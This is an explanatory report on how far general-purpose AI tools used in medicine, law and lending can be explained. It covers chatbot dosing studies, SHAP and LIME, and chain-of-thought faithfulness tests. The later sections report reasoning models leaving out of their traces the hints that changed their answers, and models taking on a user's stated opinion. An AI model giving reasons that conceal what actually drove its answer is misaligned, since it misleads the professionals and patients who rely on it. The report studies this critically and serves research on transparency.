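# Explainability of general-purpose AI tools in high-stakes professional decisions

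## What are general-purpose AI tools, and why can their users not see how they work?

A general-purpose AI tool is a product, such as a chatbot or a research assistant, that runs on a model able to handle many kinds of task rather than one trained for a single fixed decision. Doctors, lawyers and bankers now bring such tools questions that feed into high-stakes decisions, such as what dose to prescribe, whether to advise a guilty plea or whether to refuse a loan. A decision is high-stakes if an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, rights or finances. The tools answer in fluent prose, but the people who rely on an answer cannot trace how the tool produced it. This opacity casts doubt on the tools' explainability, which is the extent to which anyone can explain an output to a person.

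Suppose a physician must choose a dose of cefepime, an antibiotic, for a 25-year-old woman whose kidneys have stopped working and who has passed no urine for a day. Too little will fail to treat her infection, and too much can poison her nervous system. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) put this case and two about children on continuous dialysis to six chatbots between July and September 2025, mostly in their free versions. After each answer, they asked the chatbot how it had reached its conclusion.

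The replies looked expert. In 15 of 18 cases, ChatGPT's included pharmacokinetic equations, which describe how the body distributes and clears a drug. A physician in a hurry would mostly notice these equations, but the doses did not always match those the team had settled on from the literature. Agreement ranged from 28% for Google's Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians. In one answer, about a two-year-old weighing 10 kilograms, Claude converted the dialysis flow correctly and worked out how fast the child would clear the antibiotic meropenem. It then gave a dose of 320 to 400 milligrams a day without showing how it reached that figure, while the team's consensus was 800 to 1,200 milligrams. It also made a tenfold error when restating its dose as an hourly rate.

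Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and newer models have since replaced the ones the team used. But the physician still sees a dose and some reasons on the screen, and cannot see how the two are connected.

### From question to answer

The chatbot uses a large language model, which takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The same procedure produces the number in "2 grams" and the words around it.

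The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. Developers set the weights through training, so a programmer does not have to write rules about a subject such as kidneys. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this process. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. In post-training, the developer rewards outputs that people prefer or, in fields like mathematics and programming, outputs that are correct.

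Many AI products add retrieval to the model. Software searches the web or a database for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, so an answer can draw on a guideline published last week. But the model still generates the answer token by token, and it can depart from the passages. In the dosing study, Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, cited only real and relevant papers, but its doses scored just 69% for agreement with the team's.

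Before answering, leading models also write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that researchers often call a chain of thought. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including the trace, so it can break a problem into steps, try an approach and drop it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, puts the length of a trace at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

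The physician will not normally get to read this text. OpenAI withholds the raw trace of the models it hosts and offers an optional summary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for Claude, no setting returns the raw text. A separate model writes the summary, and the newest models omit even that unless the software's developer requests it. Both guides are for companies that build products on these models, so a firm that sells a medical or legal assistant running on one of them can give its customers at most a summary. Even the full trace might not reveal how the model reached its answer.

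### Why the same question gets different answers

The software usually picks the next token at random, favouring tokens with higher scores. The model gives each candidate token i a score s_i, and the probability of picking it is exp(s_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(s_j/T) over all candidates, where T is a setting called temperature. In an invented example, after the words "2 grams every", the model assigns 50% to "8" hours, 30% to "12" and 20% to "24". Two physicians who ask the same question will then get the same interval only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 66%, 24% and 11%, and near zero the software always picks the most probable token.

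In the dosing study, each investigator asked one chatbot the same questions three times, using a new browser session each time. On average, the highest recommended daily dose exceeded the lowest by 50% for OpenEvidence and by 469% for ChatGPT. Hambrick and colleagues attribute this variation to sampling, which is plausible, especially for questions to which the medical literature gives no single standard answer. They also write that language models only imitate calculations from text. Their study did not test this claim, which fits poorly with Claude's correct answer to the dialysis conversion.

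Identical requests can produce different outputs even when the software always picks the most probable token, according to several studies cited in *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026). Rounding is part of the cause, as *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) explains. Computers round as they add, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. That order can change with the number of users' requests a server processes together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and all the text after it may then differ.

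How much this matters in practice depends on the question. For *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) collected 1,600 answers from four chatbots about the medication of 100 real elderly patients, asking each question twice, eight days apart. The quality scores did not differ significantly between the two rounds. This may not contradict the dosing study, because none of these patients had kidney failure, the prompt asked for a short answer about existing prescriptions, and the chatbots were those available in October 2024. Individual answers can also change while the average score stays stable.

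Doctors are inconsistent too. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), doctors and language models rated preventive care for two patients, under long and short visits. The median standard deviation of the models' ratings was 0.40 to 0.55, depending on the scenario, compared with 0.77 to 1.39 for the doctors' ratings. Variation alone is therefore a weak reason to reject a chatbot, but a user who sees only one answer can't tell how much the next would have differed.

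### Three sources of opacity

Scale is the hardest source of opacity to remove. A model with 100 billion weights that uses all of them for every token performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per token, or about two quadrillion for a trace and answer totalling 10,000 tokens. Anyone with access to the model could record every operation with perfect accuracy, but no one could find the reason for a recommended dose in that record. The weights have no labels, because the training algorithm set them. Bengio and colleagues write that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood", and this applies to developers too. An engineer at OpenAI could explain a particular dose little better than the physician could.

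Developers of most advanced models also disclose little about their training data, methods or tests, partly to protect trade secrets. In the dosing study, Microsoft Copilot and OpenEvidence did not show users which version of the model was running, so a hospital that tested either product could not be sure it was using the same version later. Some developers withhold full reasoning traces as well. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries, and Anthropic's guide mentions preventing misuse.

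The remaining reason users cannot see how these tools work is their lack of technical knowledge. Someone who has never heard of sampling will assume a chatbot's answer is the only one it could have given, and may mistake a summary of its reasoning for the reasoning trace itself. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 27% of physicians had received no training in AI from any source, and only 11% of those with some training described it as "a lot".

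Of these three, secrecy is the one a developer could remove. OpenAI, for example, publishes gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* instructs programmers on what to do with the raw traces, which OpenAI's hosted models do not provide. Some developers, such as those of the language model Apertus, are much more open. A developer can also reduce users' ignorance with clear documentation, though hospitals, law firms and professional schools would have to do most of the teaching. Neither step would remove the problem of scale. Full disclosure would let outside researchers check what went into a model and let a hospital know when its tool had changed, but a physician still would not know why the model produced this dose for this patient.

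### How the older tools differed

Professionals used opaque software long before chatbots. A credit scoring model, for example, takes a fixed list of inputs, such as payment history and outstanding debt, and returns one number for one purpose. The simplest scores are weighted sums that anyone with the formula can recompute by hand. More complex models are opaque in much the same way as language models, but a bank still knows every input the model can receive and can compare past scores with whether borrowers repaid their loans.

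With a chatbot, the input is whatever the user types. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) notes that researchers on earlier decision software rarely had to study inputs that people write themselves, and cites evidence that details as irrelevant as a pronoun or the syntax of a prompt can alter the output. The paper also reviews 113 papers on decisions made with language models and identifies 17 patterns in how the person and the model divide the work. When the patterns were tried on real diagnostic cases, the choice of pattern could change the model's output. Two physicians with the same patient may therefore be using, in effect, different tools. Testing the chatbot as one physician uses it is a weaker guide to how it will perform for the other than a bank's test of its credit model is to how that model will perform on the next applicant.

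The older models also gave no reasons for their outputs. A credit model returned a number, and someone had to build a separate technique to explain it to the bank or the applicant. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), language models instead supply a palatable explanation for any answer, with no guarantee that the answer is correct or that the explanation reflects how the model arrived at it.

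A chatbot's explanation of its answer is not guaranteed to describe how it produced that answer. When the physician asks a chatbot how it reached its conclusion, the model generates a probable continuation of the text so far, which includes the original question, its answer and the request for reasons. It does not look up a log of the earlier computation. In the dosing study, asking for an explanation sometimes produced a different dose.

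### Trust, reliance and current use

Trust is an attitude towards a tool, while reliance means acting on its output. The two often go together, but a lawyer can distrust a chatbot and still paste its paragraph into a brief, and a physician can think highly of one and still look up every dose. Palod and colleagues measured the two separately in their experiment by asking participants to judge whether each answer was correct, which is close to deciding to rely on it, and to rate how much they trusted it. Harm to a patient or client comes through reliance. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice while discounting evidence against it, also concerns reliance.

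Surveys of the professions mostly measure use. In early 2026, the American Medical Association reported that 81% of physicians used AI in their practice, but this included "any awareness or use". A smaller share, 72%, had built at least one application into their work. 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis. These figures cover all kinds of AI, not only chatbots. 40% of the physicians were as concerned about AI as they were excited.

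Surveys of lawyers cover general-purpose tools in more detail. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier, and Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports a higher share among more than 700 respondents. In Texas, legal research was the most common purpose. Of the Texas attorneys who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT, about twice as many as used Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular product made for lawyers.

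## What does it mean for such a tool to be explainable?

Regulators, standards bodies and researchers have not agreed on a definition of explainability, so a hospital and a law firm that both insist on an explainable tool may want different things. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), written for the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors around the world, compares several definitions in use and adds its own. Five US agencies, including the Federal Reserve, gave a definition in their *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published in the Federal Register. Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, gave one in a footnote to its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has another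 in its AI principles.

| Source | What explainability means | Who has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies in the Federal Register | "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs" | Not stated |
| OECD, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it | People can understand how a system reached an outcome, from information that is easy to follow | Those whom the outcome affects |
| Prudential Regulation Authority | The degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms | Someone without technical training |
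| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | The extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human | Depends on the case |

A bank could satisfy the US definition with a thousand pages of technical documentation that would be useless to a loan applicant. It might satisfy the OECD definition with a clear one-page letter to the applicant, even if the bank's engineers still didn't understand how the tool worked.

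The related term interpretability causes more confusion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use explainability for why a model recommended accepting a credit application, and interpretability for how it reached that recommendation. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does the reverse, using explainability for the "how" and interpretability for the "why". *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), from the law firm Debevoise, uses interpretability to mean how understandable and helpful the output is to its intended user. By that standard, a plain instruction to give 1 gram of a drug a day is interpretable even if nobody can trace where it came from. A hospital that writes either word into a contract should therefore define it.

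*Explainability of Large Language Models*, a review by Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), reports that researchers have traditionally distinguished interpretable models from explainable ones in the same way as the Financial Stability Institute's paper. A model is interpretable if a person can understand its inner workings directly, as with a small decision tree. A model too complex for that needs a further method to explain its output. By these definitions, every interpretable model is explainable, but not the other way round, and today's large language models can be explainable at best. Explainability is also a matter of degree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable will often have to settle for "yes, to a certain extent".

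### What there is to explain

Much of the disagreement about explainability goes away once people specify what is being explained. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021), written for NIST, defines an explanation broadly as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. This can include accounts of how the model works, why it produced a particular output, what evidence supports an answer, and how people built, tested and supervise the tool.

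Work on a model's mechanism tries to reverse-engineer the computations that turn a prompt into an answer. Developers and outside researchers need it most, since they can use it to fix a model or warn others about it, which few physicians could do. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such explanations are so complex that only people with advanced expertise can follow them.

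A person affected by a decision usually cares about one output. An applicant refused a mortgage wants to know which facts counted against her so that she can correct a mistake, appeal, or reapply with a better case. Debevoise calls this rationale explainability, and notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the specific reasons for the refusal but not to the weight of every factor. The firm suggests that a CV-scoring tool that could name the two factors that weighed most heavily would explain about as much as a human reviewer can. But it concedes that a language model's account of its own answer "almost certainly won't be accurate". The two factors would therefore have to come from another source, which the firm does not name.

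A professional deciding whether to act on an answer mostly needs grounds for believing it, such as the text of a statute or a calculation she can redo. In one scheme that Atakishiyev and colleagues describe, retrieving documents counts as a way to explain a single output. This blurs the important difference between supporting an answer and explaining how the model produced it, because a passage can support an answer even if the model didn't use it. A lawyer who reads the statute can learn whether the answer is right without learning anything about the model.

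Regulators and auditors judge a tool over thousands of decisions, so they rely heavily on accounts of the process: what data went into the model, who tested it and on what, and which steps a person still performs. An auditor investigating a complaint will also want the reasons for that particular decision. In June 2026 a working group of the AI Consortium, a forum for British regulators and the financial industry, presented an approach of this kind for generative AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that the group started from an outcome-based definition of explainability, centred on understanding decisions and whether systems behave as intended. Members proposed to meet this definition with human review, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and records that an auditor can inspect. These are the members' views, not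 official policy. The definition suits firms that cannot look inside the models they buy, which is a reason for some caution. A bank could do all this testing and record-keeping and still be unable to tell a customer the reason for a decision.

### Three ways to explain a loan decision

The best-known methods for explaining one output of an opaque model are SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. In all three, software feeds the model altered inputs and records how the output changes, so nobody needs to look inside the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that in a 2024 survey of British financial firms, SHAP was among the most widely used methods.

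An invented bank uses a model to score applicants on income and debt, and lends to anyone who scores at least 60. A typical applicant earns £40,000, owes £10,000 and scores 70. Maya earns £30,000, owes £20,000 and scores 45, so she does not get the loan. The model computes the score as 70 − x − 0.5y − 0.1xy, where x is the applicant's income shortfall from £40,000 and y is their debt above £10,000, both in thousands of pounds. The explaining software does not have this formula, but it can get the model's score for any combination of income and debt.

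| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | £10,000 | 70 |
| £30,000 | £10,000 | 60 |
| £40,000 | £20,000 | 65 |
| £30,000 | £20,000 | 45 |

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the 25-point gap between Maya and the typical applicant among the inputs. The software replaces the typical applicant's values with Maya's one at a time, in every possible order. If her income goes in first, it subtracts 10 points and her debt then subtracts 15. If her debt goes in first, it subtracts 5 points and her income then subtracts 20. Averaging over the two orders gives −15 for income and −10 for debt, which add up to −25. In practice, the software usually compares Maya with a sample of applicants rather than a single typical one, but the principle is the same.

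LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model with a simpler one that behaves similarly for applicants like Maya. The software makes slightly altered copies of her application, uses the model to score them, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. With £1,000 more income she would score 47, and with £1,000 less, 43. With £1,000 less debt she would score 46.5, and with £1,000 more, 43.5. For applications close to Maya's, the fitted rule therefore adds 2 points for each extra £1,000 of income and subtracts 1.5 for each extra £1,000 of debt. The rule may not hold for applicants less like her. For an applicant with the same income who owes only £10,000, an extra £1,000 of income adds 1 point.

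A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the decision. Changing only one input, Maya could bring her score to exactly 60 by earning £37,500 or by cutting her debt to £10,000. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think such explanations may suit consumers better than technical ones. But someone has to decide what counts as the smallest change. The change in income is smaller in pounds, but Maya may find it easier to pay off £10,000 than to get a 25% rise.

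### Where these methods go wrong

According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, and this leaves room for manipulation. SHAP's −15 and −10, for example, depend on the choice of the typical applicant. If the bank instead compares Maya with a typical borrower on her own income, who owes £10,000 and scores 60, then income contributes nothing and debt accounts for the whole 15-point difference. Both calculations are correct, so a bank that wanted to avoid citing income could choose the second.

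Explanations can also be unstable: a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation. Suppose the model also deducts 20 points from anyone who owes more than £20,500. This changes neither Maya's score nor that of her neighbour, who has the same income, owes £19,000 and scores 46.5. But some of LIME's altered copies of Maya now owe more than £20,500. If the copies owe £1,000 more or less than the real applicant, the software would estimate that another £1,000 of debt lowers Maya's score by 11.5 points and her neighbour's by 1.5. The difference reflects a real drop in the model's scores, but two people with almost the same application and score would get explanations that look unrelated.

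Maya's explanation would also be inaccurate. It implies that paying off £1,000 would gain her 11.5 points, when the model would give her 1.5, because the weighted sum turns a sudden drop into a steady slope. Some inaccuracy is unavoidable whenever a simple model stands in for a complicated one, since a perfect stand-in would be as complicated as the original.

### Why they transfer poorly to text

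Maya's application has two inputs, and the software can replace either with a typical value, such as a typical income. A physician's question about an antibiotic might run to 200 tokens, and there is no typical word to put in place of "kidneys". If the software deletes the word instead, the prompt may no longer read like anything a person would write, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may refuse to answer unnatural text. An exact SHAP calculation also needs a score for every combination of inputs, which means four scores for Maya's application and a 61-digit number of scores for 200 tokens. Software can estimate the result from a sample of combinations, but every extra run of a large model takes time and money.

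It is also unclear which number the software should explain, because a chatbot's answer has no score. The software could use the probability of the token "1" in "1 gram a day", but that probability also depends on wording. The model could have recommended the same dose as "500 mg twice daily", or opened with a warning about side effects. Forcing the model to choose one of three listed doses would solve this, but the software would then be explaining a different task from the one the physician set.

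Many methods that judge an explanation by altering the input rest on three assumptions, which the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg identified in 2020. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of these holds for language models. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a comma can change the result. A model may also rely on what it learned in training rather than on the text it is given, and still label a review as positive or negative after every word that expresses a feeling has been deleted.

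The assumption of independence is the weakest of the three because it fails even for Maya's bank. Her low income lowers her score by 10 points on its own, but by 20 once her debt has been counted. SHAP averages these effects to −15, which doesn't show that the two inputs make each other worse. Such interactions are common in sentences, where "not" can reverse the meaning of everything after it.

Counterfactual explanations also lose much of their value. For a chatbot, the smallest change to the prompt that alters the recommended dose might be a comma. That explanation would be true, and it would usefully show that the answer is fragile, but it would give the physician no medical reason to prefer one dose to the other.

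### Faithful, plausible and verifiable

Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for explainable systems. An explainable system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs (explanation), in a form its intended readers can understand (meaningful), and these correctly reflect how it produced the output (explanation accuracy). It also operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output (knowledge limits).

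The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a system can satisfy it with reasons that are both false and unintelligible. The second and third can conflict, because detail that makes an explanation more accurate also makes it harder for most people to follow. The knowledge limits principle suits older tools better than chatbots. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classification system that is shown a picture of an apple and reports that it found no bird. A general-purpose tool has no comparable boundary because its makers designed it to take almost any question, so much depends on whether it can detect when its confidence is low.

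Explanation accuracy is close to what researchers on language models call faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Plausibility is the extent to which a reader finds the explanation convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues, again drawing on Jacovi and Goldberg, stress that plausibility depends on the reader. For example, technical vocabulary may convince a patient while a doctor spots the flaw in the argument. Plausibility also requires more than being meaningful in NIST's sense, because a reader can understand an explanation and still reject it.

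Neither property shows whether the answer is right. If a model reaches a wrong answer, a faithful explanation will accurately describe how it did so. Verifiability is the extent to which a reader can judge, from what the tool shows, whether its answer is correct. A tool can provide this without revealing anything about how the model works. A highly verifiable answer can still be false, but the reader can then tell that it is.

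Each of the three can occur alone. A lawyer might ask how long her client has to appeal and get the answer "30 days".

- The explanation is that "30" is the number that most often followed similar words in the training text. If that is what happened, the explanation is faithful. It will not convince the lawyer that 30 is right for this court, and it gives her nothing to check.
- The explanation is that a month gives both sides a fair chance to consider the judgment. This sounds sensible, so it is plausible. But it had no influence on the answer, and she can't use it to tell whether the court allows 30 days or 28.
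- The tool shows only the text of the court's rule on deadlines, which the software looked up after the model had answered. The rule played no part in producing the answer, so it is not a faithful explanation, and it offers no argument that could persuade her. But she can read it and see whether the answer is correct.

Faithfulness is the hardest of these for a user to judge, because she would need to know what happened inside the model. Researchers have had to devise special tests for it. A user can judge plausibility immediately, which is part of the danger, because an unfaithful explanation that reads well looks just like a faithful one.

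### One drug answer with four explanations

In the earlier example of the physician with a 25-year-old patient whose kidneys have stopped working, a tool might recommend 1 gram of cefepime a day. The same answer could come with any of four explanations, all invented for this example.

The first is about the mechanism. A researcher with access to the model's weights reports that a pattern of activity associated with kidney failure was strong while the model generated the dose. When she suppressed the pattern, the model recommended 2 grams twice a day. The physician can conclude that the model lowered the dose because of the kidney failure, as it should, but not that it lowered the dose by the right amount. Such a report would also reach the physician too late to treat the patient.

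Alternatively, the tool can generate a written explanation of its output, such as that the kidneys clear cefepime from the body, so a patient whose kidneys have failed needs less of it. The physician knows this is correct, but it would support half a gram just as well as 1 gram, and she can't tell whether it influenced the dose the tool gave. An explanation with an error in it could still be useful, because if it had described this patient's kidney function as normal, she would have had good reason to discard the answer.

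If the tool instead shows the dosing table from the drug's label, she can compare the dose with the row for kidney failure. This is the only one of the four explanations that lets her check the dose itself. She still has to check that the table is genuine and current, and that it applies to someone whose kidneys failed only recently and who may soon start dialysis. These checks require medical knowledge, but no knowledge of language models.

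The last explanation is a record of how the hospital tested the tool. The hospital's pharmacists asked the version now in use 200 dosing questions and agreed with 190 of its answers, or 95%. Only 20 of the questions were about kidney failure, and the pharmacists agreed with 16 of those answers. The relevant figure for this patient is therefore 80%, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 56% and 94%. This is enough for the physician to decide to look up the dose before prescribing it, but she cannot learn from the record whether this answer is wrong.

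## Do the reasons a model gives match how it reached its answer?

In the cefepime example, the physician could not tell whether the tool's written explanation had influenced the dose, and researchers can't tell by reading it either. They test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the question, the reasoning trace or the numbers inside the model, then observing whether the answer and the stated reasons change too. The stated reasons often leave out something that changed the answer, but how often depends heavily on the model and the test.

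A model's reasons can influence its answer only if the model writes them first, as it does in a reasoning trace. An explanation that a user requests afterwards can still be accurate, but editing that explanation wouldn't help researchers find out where the answer came from. Most of the tests below therefore concern traces.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test starts with a multiple-choice question. The researcher records the model's answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful reasoning trace should mention it. The researcher then calculates the share of switched answers whose reasoning traces mention the hint.

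Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models often chose that position for the new question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The explanations never mentioned the ordering and gave detailed arguments for whichever option the model had picked.

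In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces. They planted six kinds of hint in exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is faithful.

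*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The low rates from 2025 therefore do not hold for all reasoning models.

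How often the traces mentioned a hint's influence also depended on the kind of hint. When the prompt contained the user's own opinion, they mentioned its influence in only 53.9% of cases. A lawyer who types "I think this claim is out of time, am I right?" gives this kind of hint without meaning to. The trace may then give legal grounds for her view without mentioning that she suggested it.

Even if the trace mentions the hint, the answer may not, so a professional who sees only the answer may never learn of it. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers, and concludes that the models systematically suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that an answer leaves out most of what is in a trace.

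None of these percentages is very precise. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The models tested are also older than the leading models of late 2026. When a developer releases only summaries of the reasoning traces, outside testers can score only the summaries, not the traces themselves.

### Asking the model to declare what swayed it

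One possible remedy is to instruct the model to report any hints. For *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested this in December 2025 on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using hints that always pointed to a wrong option. With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. When told that researchers were monitoring their reasoning, they mentioned it in 21.8%, which was not a significant difference. When explicitly instructed to look for hints and report them, they mentioned the hint in 100% of trials.

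But under that instruction, the models also reported hints in 68.2% of control trials, which contained none. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and the rate at which the models followed wrong hints rose by 23.7 points. A physician who adds "tell me if anything in my question influenced you" to every prompt may therefore get a worse answer, and may be told every time that something in the question had an influence.

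The 20.7% is not comparable with Anthropic's rates because it covers all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it. The 68.2% may be too high because Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint", which would also match a denial such as "I see no hints".

Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and 99.4% of the answers were yes. Mehta takes this as a sign that the models had perceived the hints and chosen not to report them. This is weak evidence, because the hint was still in the conversation when Mehta asked, and the wording of the question suggested that there was one.

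### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test does not distinguish a false account from an incomplete one. Any readable account of a model's computation must omit most of it, and the hint may be part of what is omitted. To test whether traces that had failed the hint test still contributed to the answer, they replaced each one with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. Across three small models, it changed for more than 20% of the failed traces in many settings, and for 60% in one.

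The researchers also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through a trace that never mentions it. In an invented example, the probability of the hinted answer is 10% for the original question with its original trace. The researchers add the hint but keep the original trace, and the probability rises to 40%, so the hint has a direct effect of 30 points. They then remove the hint but insert the trace that the model wrote under its influence. If the probability is now 35%, the hint has an indirect effect of 25 points, which can only have come through the trace. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. So at least some of the time, the trace affected the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already settled on.

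Another of their results is less persuasive. They generated 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance approached 90% at k = 16, which they took as a sign that the model was using the hint all along and sometimes left it out of the text. But the chance rises with k by construction. If 8 of 128 traces mention the hint, a single trace has a 6% chance of mentioning it, while a set of 16 has a 67% chance of including at least one mention. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the chance barely rose for some other kinds of hint, so the measure must reflect a real difference. That may be right, but the program they used to detect mentions missed 69% of them, and 64% of those it reported were false.

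Whether a reasoning trace is incomplete or false matters less to a professional than to a researcher. A lawyer who wants to know whether her own remark swayed the answer can't find out from a trace that omits the remark, even if the trace did contribute to the answer.

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Researchers can also alter the model's written reasoning without changing the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer immediately. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the part they removed or changed.

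In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model continued to 6%, which was not among the options, and settled on 4.67%. The edit led the model to a wrong answer, which shows that its answer depended on the written steps in this case.

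Lanham and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning changed its final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. On the easiest science questions, the model scored 96% with or without reasoning, so it rarely needed the reasoning to answer correctly. Larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks, probably because they could do more of the tasks without it.

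They also found evidence against two other ways a trace might mislead. Replacing the trace with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, which suggests that the model wasn't using the extra computing time from a longer trace for something it never wrote down. Paraphrasing the trace left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the wording didn't contain a code that people can't read.

Later work adapted the method. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adds a sentence supporting a wrong option to the end of a reasoning model's trace and checks whether the model then chooses that option. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps at different positions while tracking the model's internal states, to find where the steps have the most influence.

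The result of an edit is ambiguous whether or not the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may have used the step originally and then reached the same result another way after the edit. In one case, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers had deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". If the answer changes, this may be because the edited text is unlike anything the model would write, as Barez and colleagues point out.

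Models also correct their own mistakes without showing the correction in the text. Barez and colleagues describe a reasoning trace that gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct length, 13, when adding up the sides. Anyone who followed the written steps would have got the wrong perimeter.

### Changing the factor that the model called decisive

A physician can test a stated reason from an ordinary account. If the tool attributes the 1-gram dose to kidney failure, she can ask again about an otherwise identical patient with normal kidney function. If the dose stays at 1 gram, kidney failure was probably not the deciding factor. If it rises, the stated reason has passed one check. She can also change a detail that is irrelevant according to the explanation, such as the patient's occupation, and the dose should stay the same.

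*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to be consistent, describes a general way to test a model's description of its own behaviour. The description implies certain answers to related questions, and a scoring function compares these with the answers the model gives. The function could return 0 if they agree and −1 if they don't. The average score over many questions measures how well the description matches the model's behaviour.

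Pres and colleagues propose training models to raise such scores, alongside the usual training for correct answers. Consistency alone would not be enough, since a model that gave every patient the same dose could be perfectly consistent. They also cite a controlled experiment in which consistency training made a model more likely to agree with its users.

The physician would need to ask each version of the question several times, because the dose can change even when the question doesn't, as it did in the study by Hambrick and colleagues. If the tool recommends 1 gram in nine out of ten answers with kidney failure and eight out of ten without it, then kidney failure has almost no effect on the recommended dose.

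A true reason can also fail the test. Suppose a legal claim fails both because it is out of time and because there was never a contract. The tool cites the missed deadline as its reason. The lawyer changes the date to fall within the deadline and asks again, and the tool still concludes, correctly, that the claim fails. She should therefore check whether the stated reason has changed, as well as whether the conclusion has.

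### Changing the numbers inside the model

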